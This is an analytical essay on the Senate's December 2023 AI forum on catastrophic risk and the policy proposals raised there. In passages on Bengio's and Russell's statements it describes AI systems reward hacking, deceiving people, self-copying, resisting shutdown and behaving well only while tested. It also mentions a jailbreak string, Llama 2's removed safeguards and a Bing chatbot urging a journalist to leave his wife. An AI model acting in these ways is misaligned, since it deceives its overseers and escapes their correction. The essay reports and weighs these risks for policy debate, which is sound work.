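Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, described two problems in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). The first is alignment, which nobody knew how to achieve in an advanced AI system. The second is that even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous if its owners used its power to dominate everyone else. Solving the first problem might make the second worse, because an aspiring dictator could then rely on the system to obey.

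A harmful goal need not involve hatred or consciousness. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, called machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. In this sense even a chess program has an objective, which is checkmate. Bengio gave three ways in which an AI system could end up with a dangerous one:

1. Someone gives it a dangerous goal on purpose, for instance by telling a powerful system to preserve itself above all else. Bengio noted that some AI researchers had said publicly that they wanted AI to replace humanity. He thought that deliberately acting toward such a goal should be a crime.
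2. Developers fail to build in the goals and limits they want. Researchers had found a sequence of characters that, typed before a request, made ChatGPT answer questions it would normally refuse, including questions about weapons.
3. Training rewards the wrong thing. Developers cannot write down human morality as a formula, so they reward a model for good behavior and penalize it for bad behavior. The model may learn to pursue the reward itself, like a student who cares only about grades and steals the exam answers. A very capable system might take control from its operators so that it could supply its own rewards. Bengio called this reward hacking.

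A system cannot achieve its goal after someone switches it off, so resisting shutdown would serve almost any goal. Bengio thought an advanced system might deceive people, gather resources, form alliances or copy itself to other computers. Each of these actions could lead to conflict with people.

The evidence for this argument was uneven. The character sequence shows that OpenAI did not fully control ChatGPT's behavior, but it does not show that ChatGPT had a harmful goal of its own. For reward hacking, Bengio relied on theoretical results about AI systems more capable than those of 2023. He accepted that nobody can be very confident about a danger that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. But he wrote that all the academic work he knew of made catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one."

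Bengio also described a slower loss of control that requires no hostile act by a machine. Suppose a bank lets AI approve loans because human staff are slower and cost more. Its competitors do the same to keep up, and checking each decision soon costs more than any of them wants to pay. If this happened across companies, armies and governments, people could stop making the important decisions.

Russell's main example was the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. An AI system can likewise cause terrible results by achieving exactly the objective its designers gave it, if they described poorly what they wanted. Russell saw an early case in social media algorithms, whose designers wanted more clicks. He wrote that the algorithms learned to manipulate people and polarize societies.

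The claim in that example came from theory and simulations, as Russell (2023) explained in fuller testimony that summer, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. Researchers could not run large experiments to test it because the platforms would not cooperate. The example illustrates how a bad objective could cause harm, but it doesn't establish how much harm social media algorithms have done.

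Russell had a different worry about language models, because their developers do not give them a fixed objective. They train a model to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell, win elections or find a partner. A model might pick up some of these aims, and nobody could look inside it to check. His example was a conversation in which an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The chatbot may only have been continuing a familiar kind of love story, and one conversation cannot show that it had a lasting goal. Russell's main point was that its developers could not tell whether it had one.

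### What Bengio wanted governments to do

Bengio asked for rules that would apply mainly to the most capable systems:

- A developer would have to show, with scientific evidence, that a potentially catastrophic system was safe before fully training it and before deploying it. Governments could stop development or deployment.
- A regulator would hold a secure "one-way off-switch" for such systems. One-way presumably means that the regulator could shut a system down but not restart it or control it.
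- A compute threshold, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, would help determine which systems the regulator examined.
- Governments would register and monitor very advanced models, and keep track of the hardware needed to train them.
- A regulator, and not a company's chief executive, would decide whether a developer could release a powerful model's weights.
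- Several nonprofit laboratories, with government funding and spread over several democracies, would work on alignment and on defenses against dangerous AI.

Bengio also wanted international agreements, perhaps with a penalty: countries that did not sign could lose access to the AI supply chain.

The off-switch was partly a reply to the objection that a developer could simply unplug a dangerous system. Bengio said that an unscrupulous developer might not want to, and that an honest one might hesitate if the system was making a lot of money. A regulator would have neither reason to hold back. But the switch works only if the regulator knows where every copy is. It could fail if a system had copied itself elsewhere, and it would be hard to use on an open-weight model with thousands of copies. Bengio's plan therefore depends on his proposed restrictions on open release.

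He supported those restrictions by citing Meta's Llama 2. Researchers had removed its protections against misuse with little effort and a few hundred dollars. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) nevertheless said "we can all agree" that competition in the open source community could help make AI safer if leading developers took a more open approach. Bengio saw benefits in openness but thought releasing the most capable models could lead to catastrophe. Russell thought open models dramatically increased every current risk he had described.

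Bengio chose computation as a measure because regulators need to know which systems to examine before anyone has built them, and the most capable systems of 2023 had all needed extensive training. He acknowledged that the threshold would have to change as the technology became more efficient. Anton Korinek's growth figures from the workforce forum imply that better algorithms alone let developers get 2.5 times as much from the same computation each year. At that rate, after three years a model just below a fixed threshold could perform like one that had originally needed about 16 times as much computation.

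The threshold could also miss small, specialized systems. Bengio himself wrote that an AI able to design a lethal virus would be very dangerous even if it was bad at everything else. Such a system might need much less computation than a general-purpose chatbot.

Bengio's plan for several laboratories was meant to avoid a single point of failure. If only one laboratory had a very powerful AI system, a coup, theft or accident there could leave everyone else defenseless. With several, the others could respond. But more laboratories also mean more places where something can go wrong. If each of five laboratories had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its system, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 23 percent. The plan makes sense only if the other laboratories could contain the damage, which nobody could demonstrate in 2023. Bengio warned against starting a race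 that would create the danger the laboratories were supposed to prevent. He wanted independent academics, civil society and other countries to have seats on a governing board.

### Russell's red lines

Russell proposed, as a basic principle of regulation, that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to a regulator that an AI system is safe before releasing it, as the makers of medicines and aircraft and the operators of nuclear plants already do. Bengio likewise compared AI with a new drug, for which the pharmaceutical company has the burden of proof.

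Both men thought this rule would redirect money into research as well as block dangerous products. To show that a system was safe, a company would need to pay for research into how it worked, rather than release it without understanding it and wait for the government to find the faults.

Russell admitted that "safe" was too vague to be a legal requirement. He therefore suggested starting with behavior that is obviously unacceptable, and asked for proof that a system would never:

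- copy itself or break into other computer systems
- reveal classified information relevant to national security
- defame real people

A system that crossed one of these red lines would have to come off the market immediately, and its provider might have to pay a fine. Russell called the red lines necessary but not sufficient, since a system could cause harm without crossing any of them.

For open models, he wanted every copy to register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down. He wrote in the same statement that the guardrails on open models were trivially easy to remove. Anyone who could remove them could probably remove the shutdown code too. The rule might work with hardware that would not run unregistered copies. Without such hardware, the rule would in practice come close to a ban on open-weight releases.

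### What they had already told the Senate in July

Both men had already presented their ideas to the Senate on 25 July 2023, when they testified under oath to a Judiciary subcommittee with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Elizabeth Warren preferred this kind of public hearing to the forums. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, lists five senators as present, about as many as the four hosts and two colleagues whom Miller recorded at the December session.

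Russell reused much of his July testimony, including the King Midas problem, the burden of proof and most of the red lines, some of it almost word for word. The red line on secrets had covered any proprietary or secret information in the training data, but in December he narrowed it to classified information. He referred the forum to that testimony for proposals he did not repeat, including licenses for AI providers, a new federal agency and a right to know whether one is talking to a person or a machine.

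Bengio (2023) organized the July version, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, around four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well it is aligned, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. In December he kept registration based on computation, limits on access to the most capable models, and the network of laboratories, and he added the off-switch. He no longer mentioned several of his most intrusive ideas, such as tying every social media account to a person who had shown identification, or banning some training methods until there was clear evidence that they were safe.

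Some of the answers the two gave to questions in July are more revealing than their December statements. Bengio told the subcommittee that good regulation might make a rogue AI less likely by "maybe a factor of 100". He gave no starting probability, so he was mainly expressing how much he thought regulation could help. Russell said he preferred mathematical guarantees of safety to a developer's best efforts.

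### Whether anyone could supply the proof

A mathematical proof of safety requires a precise definition of the forbidden behavior and enough understanding of the system to show that the behavior cannot occur. In 2023 nobody understood a large language model that well. Two of Russell's three red lines are also hard to define. Whether a sentence is defamatory depends on facts about the person and on the judgment of a court. A developer cannot check a model for classified information without knowing what is classified, so the government would have to run that test.

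Self-replication is a more promising case because it involves specific actions on a computer. A developer might prove, for example, that the machines around the model will block it from sending its own weights elsewhere. This would prove that the model is contained, but would show little about how it would behave outside. Russell suggested a similar approach for the long term, in which computers would run only programs that came with a proof of their own safety, which the hardware would check. Computer scientists had developed this method for ordinary software in the 1990s, but few people used it.

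Testing, the obvious alternative to proof, cannot establish that something will never happen. Suppose a chatbot defames nobody in a million test conversations. Statisticians could then be 95 percent confident that it defames someone in fewer than about three conversations per million. If people hold 100 million conversations with it a day, it could still defame someone in about 300 of them.

Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but people who want to misuse a model will look for situations that the testers missed. Ordinary tests would probably never have included the character sequence that defeated ChatGPT's restrictions. Russell's July testimony gives a stronger example, from the board game Go. Some Go programs had ratings more than 1,000 points above the best human player's, yet his research group found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but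 legal style that would not trouble a human opponent.

Russell acknowledged in July that nobody knew how to write a useful safety criterion that would rule out only the systems that threaten human existence. He called existing methods of making language models safer "highly porous", and compared them to a nuclear plant that constantly leaks and often explodes. Under his proposal, providers would have to meet the safety criteria anyway: "If that's not possible, so be it." ChatGPT had already invented accusations against real people, so a regulator who applied the defamation rule literally would have had to take it off the market. Russell saw this as a reason for companies to design better systems, though an opponent could fairly call the rule a ban on chatbots.

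His comparisons with other industries support a weaker rule. Regulators approve medicines on the basis of trials, which can miss rare side effects. Russell told the July hearing that regulators originally required evidence that a nuclear plant would have no more than one major accident in 10,000 years, and that the standard later rose to one in 10 million. Engineers could calculate these probabilities because they understood reactors. The comparisons are a good argument for making companies provide the evidence, but they don't show that companies can provide certainty, or that anyone can yet calculate the risk from an AI system in the same way.

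Bengio's version was easier to satisfy in one respect, because he asked for evidence that a system was "sufficiently safe" and accepted that safety might never be perfect. But he wanted the evidence before full training, which made it harder to provide because the finished model would not yet exist to test. A developer could test smaller models or describe its precautions, though Bengio did not specify what evidence would be enough.

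In July, Amodei supported testing models for dangerous abilities or behavior before release, including tests by outsiders. He also called the science of testing AI immature. In the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee record, he said he expected that at least once, developers would test a system and wrongly conclude it was safe, so regulators would also need a way to recall such a system.

A government could have introduced recall sooner than the rest of Russell's plan, because it requires only evidence that a system has misbehaved, not proof that it never will. Russell thought the threat of recall would make companies try harder to understand their products, since a long recall could put them out of business. A recall comes after the harm, which may be acceptable for defamation, where a court can award damages. But it doesn't help against a system that people can no longer switch off, which was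 the danger that worried Russell most.

### Titus on measuring the added risk

Alexander Titus led a research group on AI and the life sciences at the University of Southern California and had been the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology. He also served on a national commission on biotechnology and security with Todd Young, one of the forum's hosts. *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (Titus, 2023) covered only one catastrophic scenario, in which AI helps someone cause a pandemic or build a biological weapon.

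He wanted the senators to keep asking how much AI increases this risk beyond what already exists without it. Experts who tested language models had told him that the models could gather information useful to an attacker. Each time, he asked how much of that information was already on the internet. As far as he knew, nobody had made the comparison.

To make the comparison, researchers could give the same harmless but difficult task to two groups of volunteers, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and an AI model. If 10 percent of the first group succeeded, a success rate of 11 percent in the second would mean the model added little, while 40 percent would mean it added a lot. Testing only the second group could not show whether the model helped more than the internet alone.

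This is a good criticism of some of the evidence senators had heard. In July, Russell cited an experiment in which chatbots gave MIT students worrying advice on pathogens within an hour. He did not mention any comparison with what the students could have found on their own. Amodei came closer to answering Titus's question. He told the July hearing that some of the necessary knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. He did not say how much this raised the risk, but he expected the risk to become substantial within two or three years.

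Titus asked Congress to avoid a single rule for AI in the life sciences, because chatbots and specialized design tools for biologists carry different risks. He also asked it to consult economists, doctors, ethicists, patients and social scientists as well as AI developers and security experts, an approach he called "violet teaming". Finally, he asked it to establish baselines and keep measuring new models against them.

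Titus said Congress could underestimate the danger and let the technology advance without any way of measuring it, or overestimate the danger and restrict useful tools. He called the second mistake a doomsday scenario of its own that people rarely discussed, in which patients would die because new drugs came late and people would go hungry because food production had stopped improving. Restrictions could also make a pandemic worse if they held back AI that could help scientists respond to a new disease.

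Marc Andreessen had made a cruder version of this argument in October, when he treated slowing AI as a cause of deaths. Titus was more careful, since he accepted that evidence could justify limits. He also supported better screening by companies that make DNA to order, without waiting for the baselines. But he applied his standard unevenly, because he wanted measurements of the risk from AI but gave no estimate of how many treatments any particular rule would delay. He suggested that economists could help with this estimate. His research group's work was developing risk measurements, so it might have benefited if Congress had followed his advice.

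### Cummings on harm that has already happened

Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, wrote mostly about people AI was already hurting. *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Cummings, 2023) uses the term "data trauma" for the damage that biased systems do to people, families and communities. A system that learns from records of past injustices can repeat them, as the Optum hospital tool from the fourth forum did.

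Cummings wanted auditors to consider trauma when they examine a system, and to involve the communities it affects. Developers would have a "duty of repair" as well as a duty of care. An ordinary bias audit might show that a tool wrongly denied help to one group more often than to another. Under her approach, auditors would presumably also examine how those refusals affected people and what the developer owed them. She did not explain how an auditor would measure trauma, or how to separate the effect of an algorithm from that of poverty or past discrimination. Until someone does, a regulator would struggle to turn her proposal into a rule.

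Cummings was concerned about catastrophic risk, though some of her language sounded skeptical. She asked how to prepare for doomsday scenarios before they happen and worried about algorithms that could go rogue, but she also included "the apocalyptic imagination" and "fantasies of cataclysmic destruction" in what she called the doomsday script. She objected that the discussion had left out trauma. Russell tried to avoid this kind of objection by listing bias, disinformation and job losses before he turned to AGI, and by writing that he did not want anyone to neglect existing harms.

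### Chang on the pace of China's progress

Huey-Meei Chang studied Chinese science and technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She wrote her statement, *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (Hannas and Chang 2023), with William Hannas, a colleague who had worked with her at the Central Intelligence Agency. They said they had no solution to the problem of AI safety. They wanted to solve what they called the "calibration problem" of deciding how fast the United States should develop AI, and how much risk it should accept, when it does not know how fast China is moving.

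Hannas and Chang proposed a national center that would follow Chinese AI through open sources, such as scientific papers and official plans. They estimated that the United States probably had fewer than 100 specialists who could do this work in Chinese, while about 100,000 people in China tracked foreign science and technology. Congressional committees had liked the idea of such a center but could not agree on who should own it. Hannas and Chang had spent much of their careers in this field, so they had an interest in its funding. But their argument does not depend on whether China is ahead or behind, because American officials would make better decisions if they knew which was true.

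They did think the American lead was fragile. Chinese companies could copy good ideas quickly, and might gain more from practical applications than from having the best model. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had just launched a Chinese language model built on the design of Meta's open model Llama. China was also funding routes to AGI that did not rely on huge amounts of data and that Western analysts had mostly ignored.

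Some of their evidence supports more than one conclusion. To show that China was close behind, they cited a study by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao, which found the best Chinese language models not far behind the best Western ones. With Helen Toner, Ding and Xiao had also written the article that Hannas and Chang cited for the opposing view that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down for a while. Russell was closer to that view. A month after visiting Chinese institutions that worked on AGI, he told the July hearing that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. In his opinion, the Chinese had mostly built inferior copies of American systems.

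Better information about China would solve only half of the calibration problem. If the proposed center reported that Chinese laboratories were six months behind, a senator who thought AGI was likely to escape human control could support using that time for safety work, while one who mainly feared Chinese dominance might want to go faster. Hannas and Chang leaned toward the second view, writing that letting China reach AGI first was at least as dangerous as neglecting safety in the narrow sense.

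Bengio and Russell wanted agreements that included China. Russell thought this was possible because every country has an interest in keeping AI under human control, and he pointed to past agreements on nuclear safety and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That interest may not be enough if the American and Chinese governments each think the other is cheating. A center like the one Chang proposed could also help by giving American officials some idea of whether China was keeping its promises.

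### Whether to act before the evidence is in

Bengio accepted that the timing and likelihood of a catastrophe were uncertain, but argued that this was a reason to act because the damage could be so great. He and the two other winners of the 2018 Turing Award expected AGI in anything from a few years to a few decades, and safety research and new laws would also take years. Russell thought it far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late. In July he had recounted how Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and came up with the nuclear chain reaction.

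The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. It supports any particular law less strongly, since experts have also predicted many breakthroughs that did not come. Russell himself doubted that larger language models alone would lead to AGI.

Titus wanted evidence first, at least for most restrictions. He wrote that "we cannot prove an absence of risk", but Russell and Bengio wanted developers to do something close to that. If Titus was right, a strict burden of proof would block useful systems as well as dangerous ones. He preferred to measure how the risk changed and act when a model clearly increased it. This resembles a capabilities-based risk regime, in which rules depend on what a system can do rather than on its size or field of use.

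They disagreed partly because they were considering different dangers. Titus wrote about people who misuse AI. Before a model is released, researchers can compare what those people could do with and without it. Loss of control has no such baseline, because no earlier technology could deceive its operators or resist being switched off. A system capable of deception might also behave well during a test. If someone runs the tests in time, waiting for evidence is therefore more reasonable for the risk Titus studied than for the one that worried Bengio and Russell.

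The two approaches could also work together. Bengio wanted developers to supply scientific evidence of safety but did not say what kind. For biological risk, that evidence could sensibly include a comparison with a baseline, which the developer could pay for. Bengio and Titus would still have disagreed about what to do with a model while the results were uncertain. Bengio would have kept a potentially catastrophic model off the market, but Titus would have wanted to know what society lost by doing so.

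Cummings argued that much of the evidence already existed, because biased systems had harmed people. Chang also wanted more evidence, but about a rival country, China, rather than the technology itself. She and Hannas gave more attention than the others to a drawback of waiting, which was that a pause to gather evidence in the United States would not necessarily stop work in China.

In his closing statement, Schumer said everyone could agree that AI had immediate and long-term risks, that guardrails were necessary to prevent a race to the bottom, and that the federal government should help alignment research move quickly. He did not say who should have to prove that an AI system was safe, or how much evidence of danger Congress would need before it acted.

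## 6 December 2023: how executives and advocates answered

Schumer began the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 participants no more than 30 seconds to state a p(doom) for AGI and a "p(hope)", presumably the chance of a very good outcome, Miller reported. One participant called the round "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely and some people gave none, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. Schumer confirmed that he had raised the subject but would not give his own figure.

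Nobody has published a list of the answers, but three participants described theirs to Miller. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, put his p(doom) somewhere in the double digits and saw little use in a more exact figure. He considered the odds unacceptably high whether they were a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette (50, 25 or about 17 percent). His written statement calls human extinction the most likely outcome, but only if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment. Someone who thought governments might stop developers from doing so could agree with that prediction and still give an overall figure well below 50 percent.

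Stuart Russell rejected the question. He called doom "a decision problem" and said that people were deciding what would happen, not predicting the weather. This is a good objection, because a p(doom) combines a guess about the technology with a guess about how governments will respond. Two experts who agreed about the technology could answer 5 percent and 50 percent if only one of them expected strict laws. Estimates of how far a particular law would reduce the risk would have helped the senators more. Still, Congress needs some idea of the size of the danger to decide how much effort the problem deserves.

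Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF, gave no number for the risk from AGI but put it in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Several other participants answered zero.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI planned to do

Neither of the two participants from leading AI developers dismissed the danger in their written statements. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AI to keep improving as developers used more computing power. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) noted that training a leading system still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, which left plenty of room for growth. He thought it might be hard to control systems that were becoming as intelligent and as aware of their surroundings as their designers. He also admitted that almost everyone who had called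 their own work one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong.

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy covers models that could directly cause large-scale devastation, either through misuse or by acting against their designers' intentions. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the federal biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens. The policy likewise requires tighter security and stronger evidence of safety for more dangerous models. If Anthropic was ready to train a more powerful model but could not meet the standards for that model's level, it would have to pause training until it could.

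Kaplan thought this would give the company a reason to solve safety problems, because each solution would allow it to build the next model. If other developers adopted similar policies, they might compete on safety in a "race to the top". He also offered the policy as a prototype for later regulation.

The pause would work only if Anthropic noticed in time that a model was dangerous. Its researchers were trying to reverse engineer the networks inside its models, so they could eventually check a model much as programmers review code. Kaplan called this a very difficult problem but thought they could solve it. The researchers also planned to train harmful traits, such as deception, into models too small to be dangerous, and to study how those traits changed with size. Kaplan argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers needed access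 to the most advanced models. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, which sells such models, and Kaplan acknowledged that acting on it could speed up the technology he worried about.

OpenAI was at an earlier stage. Aleksander Mądry led its new Preparedness team, which was to test for catastrophic risks, forecast them and help reduce them. According to Mądry, the team started with four areas:

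- persuasion tailored to individuals
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- models that act autonomously

It would also look for dangers nobody had thought of yet. OpenAI was still writing its Preparedness Framework, which would set thresholds for changing how the company secured, developed and released its models. An internal body with experts from across the company would advise on safety decisions. Mądry did not say whether that body could block a release, or what would happen if executives disagreed with it.

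OpenAI also relied on releasing gradually more powerful systems and learning from how people used and misused them. This is a sensible way to find errors that a company can correct afterwards, but it is much less suitable for a catastrophe, because there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

### Early measurements of biological risk

Some of the best evidence at the forum came from Rocco Casagrande, executive chairman of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic had asked the firm to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) describes several dozen questions that covered every stage of such a project. His team put each question to the models at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every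 question accurately at least some of the time. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that models able to give real help might exist a year later.

He also described an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which worked with Gryphon. Teams with similar training planned a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and others with a leading language model. The teams with the model did significantly better on the operational planning but about the same on the science. Titus wanted this kind of comparison and believed nobody had made one. Casagrande warned that the experiment included too few teams for a firm conclusion. The models may have been too unreliable to help with the science, or the teams may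 not have known how to use them well. Either problem could shrink as models improved and people got used to them.

### The investors' case that fears are overblown

Andrew Ng of AI Fund and Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought alarm about AI was doing damage. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) wrote that talk of extinction discouraged students from entering the field and distracted officials from products that were actually risky. He had spoken with many of the leading people who worried about extinction and still saw no plausible way for AI to cause it.

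Ng was the only participant to show in writing how he would calculate the risk. He listed the steps by which AI might take over and wipe out humanity in the next 100 years, and gave each a maximum probability:

1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: 0.1 percent.
2. Other leading systems fail to notice or stop it: 1 percent.
3. It gains the means to kill everyone, such as control of nuclear weapons: 1 percent.

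Multiplying these gives one chance in 10 million. Bourgon's p(doom) of at least 10 percent was a million times higher, though it was not limited to one scenario. Ng called his calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. He wanted agencies such as NIST and the Department of Energy to do this work properly and asked Congress to fund it.

The method is useful because it shows where people disagree. Bourgon would presumably reject the first number, since he expected developers to lose control of any smarter-than-human system they built with the knowledge of 2023. The result also depends heavily on the inputs. Giving each step a 10 percent chance would make the answer 10,000 times higher, or one in 1,000. The steps are not independent either. An AI system clever enough to deceive other AI systems would probably be better at obtaining weapons, so the later probabilities should rise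 if the earlier steps have happened.

Ng wanted Congress to regulate applications, such as medical devices and lending software, and to leave the underlying technology alone. A 100-horsepower electric motor can do more damage than a two-horsepower one, he argued, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate devices and weapons instead of motors. He opposed compute thresholds for the same reason. He preferred stricter rules for riskier uses and for products with more users, since a chatbot that talks to 100 million people can do more harm than a research project with 100 users. He also wanted large platforms to give journalists, academics and agencies the data they need to spot problems.

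The comparison with motors works well for misuse, where a person chooses the application. It does not account for loss of control, because a motor has no goals and cannot resist being switched off. If an advanced model could cause harm while its developer was still testing it, rules that applied only to the finished product would come too late.

Casado (2023) was harsher. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, he called "AI doomerism" a threat in itself and wrote that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data. He thought licensing would help the largest companies shut out startups, and that heavy regulation would give China the lead in AI. His main concern was protecting open-source AI. He argued that when anyone can inspect a program, thousands of people look for its flaws and fix them, and that university researchers needed open models because they could not afford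 to train their own.

His point about universities is strong, and Bengio also saw benefits in openness. The point about security is weaker, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Casado asserted that recent advances had solved this "blackbox" problem, but he cited no evidence, and the claim was wrong. In a statement for the same forum, Kaplan, whose company was among the leaders in this research, described the problem as very difficult.

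Casado later interviewed Young, one of the hosts, about AI policy at a summit that Andreessen Horowitz organized (Casado, 2024, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*).

### Whether financial interest explained the answers

Russell told Miller that the people who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest, including people who worked for AI companies or invested in them. He was disappointed that people's interests determined their beliefs so strongly. He was also "a little surprised" that the senators had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk.

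Nobody can check this without the individual answers, but the written statements support part of it. Ng and Casado both invested in AI. Robert Playter, chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, was also skeptical. In *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023), he called a robot doomsday implausible and saw no AGI on the immediate horizon. His company's Atlas robot could do a backflip, but he thought it might be decades before it could tie a shoelace.

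Kaplan and Mądry, however, worked for companies with far more at stake in AGI than Boston Dynamics, and both took catastrophic risk seriously. Casagrande, whose firm worked for AI developers, also took it seriously and was "surprised and dismayed" by what their models could do. Even if Russell was right that everyone who answered zero had money at stake, it doesn't follow that people with money at stake generally answered zero.

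People can also have a financial reason to raise alarm. Vijay Balasubramaniyan ran Pindrop, which sells software to detect fake voices. In *Statement of Vijay A. Balasubramaniyan* (2023), he wrote that deepfakes could cause the most significant harm of all generative AI's potential risks because they could destroy trust in anything online. He warned that three seconds of speech were enough to copy a person's voice, and he asked Congress to encourage businesses and phone companies to offer detection tools. Ng's statement lists others who gain from fear: nonprofits that raise money to fight the dangers they describe, individuals who earn speaking fees, and large companies that want rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

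University researchers also have funders. Bengio wanted governments to pay for alignment laboratories, Russell researched how to control AI, and Titus led a group that was developing the risk measurements he recommended. They may have chosen these subjects because they were already worried, so their possible benefit does not show that they were insincere. The same is true of an investor who puts money into AI because he believes it is safe.

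Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea that companies such as OpenAI were exaggerating the danger to keep out competitors. Kaplan's and Mądry's statements give that theory little support, since neither asked for licensing or any other specific law. But if Congress had used Anthropic's policy as its model, Anthropic would have had less to change than its rivals.

Russell also made an argument that did not depend on motives. He said people are entitled to be skeptical about the risk if they know how to solve the problem, and nobody in the room claimed to know. This standard is too strict, because a person can also doubt a danger after finding no plausible way for it to happen, as Ng did. But it does apply to anyone who accepted that AGI was coming soon and simply assumed that people could control it.

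### What the advocates wanted

Bourgon wanted the strictest controls, including a federal office with the power to license frontier models. Until that office existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. If the results revealed a national security emergency, the institute could stop development. In a footnote to the official copy of his statement, he pointed out a gap in Biden's executive order, which required developers to report test results but left unclear whether they had to run any tests. A company that feared a bad result could therefore avoid reporting one by not testing.

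Bourgon also wanted an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it, until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips, restrict exports to countries outside the coalition, and look into moving the most powerful chips into a few monitored data centers, with no exceptions for any military. He admitted this would probably take unprecedented cooperation. The consensus could also be far off, since MIRI thought alignment might take several generations of research, and the 17 experts in the room could not agree on whether the danger was real.

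Janet Haven, who led the research institute Data & Society, wanted Congress to start with people AI was already harming. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she cited unfair denials of medical benefits, racial bias in treatment and civil rights abuses in policing. She called hypothetical threats unprovable and unfalsifiable, and contrasted them with nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone had seen. She argued that laws against current harms would also prepare the country for future ones, because addressing either requires testing, reporting and the option not to use a system that fails.

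Some of those tools would carry over better than others. An agency with the staff and legal power to demand tests of hiring software could later demand tests of a frontier model. But an audit for racial bias would not reveal whether a model could resist shutdown, so someone would still have to develop a test for that. Haven also weakened her claim that future threats are unfalsifiable when she wrote that researchers had learned about the danger of chemical and biological weapons by testing whether AI could help design them.

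Haven also objected to the usual meaning of alignment, because a system can do exactly what its developer intends and still serve a bad purpose, such as profit at the expense of democracy. Bengio had a similar worry about a dictator using obedient AI, and he wanted democratic control of the most powerful laboratories. Haven instead wanted developers to consult the communities their products affect, from a product's design to its retirement, and in some cases to put the public's wishes ahead of their business interests.

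Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, compared warnings about "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider did not do so, and she thought it would have been wrong to stop physics research over that fear. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because physicists knew that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with even more energy for billions of years, and nobody had a similar natural experiment for AGI.

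Because experts disagreed about the risk from AGI and policymakers could not tell who was right, Omaar proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan what to do next. AI companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. The institute would be cheap and would not require anyone to believe that AGI was close. However, a company could withhold its most advanced model, and if the institute detected AGI only after someone had built it, there might be little time to act.

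Okezue Bell, president of the youth-led civil society group Fidutam, told Miller that many people in the room expected AGI very soon. There was more disagreement about whether it should be the main doomsday scenario. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* called the choice between near-term and long-term risks a false one. The group argued that discrimination, disinformation and the exploitation of low-paid data labelers could grow until they threatened democracy.

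Fidutam also criticized the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Some of the movement's wealthy supporters in the technology industry funded work on extinction risk, and Fidutam argued that this drew support away from groups that fight biased algorithms. Fidutam gave no figures, so it is hard to tell whether these donors would otherwise have funded work on bias. Fidutam itself worked on both problems. It consulted the Future of Life Institute about long-term safeguards and had members of a Stanford alignment group on its task force.

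### A regulator's veto or a company's own policy

The table compares the main positions in the written statements. It omits the AFL-CIO's Amanda Ballantyne because the U.S. Senate page lists no statement from her.

| Question | University researchers | Frontier companies | Investors | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How urgent is the danger? | Bengio and Russell: act now. Titus: measure it first | Prepare now. Kaplan: current models are not an imminent concern | Fears are overblown | Bourgon: extreme. Haven: current harms come first. Omaar: unknown. Fidutam: tackle both |
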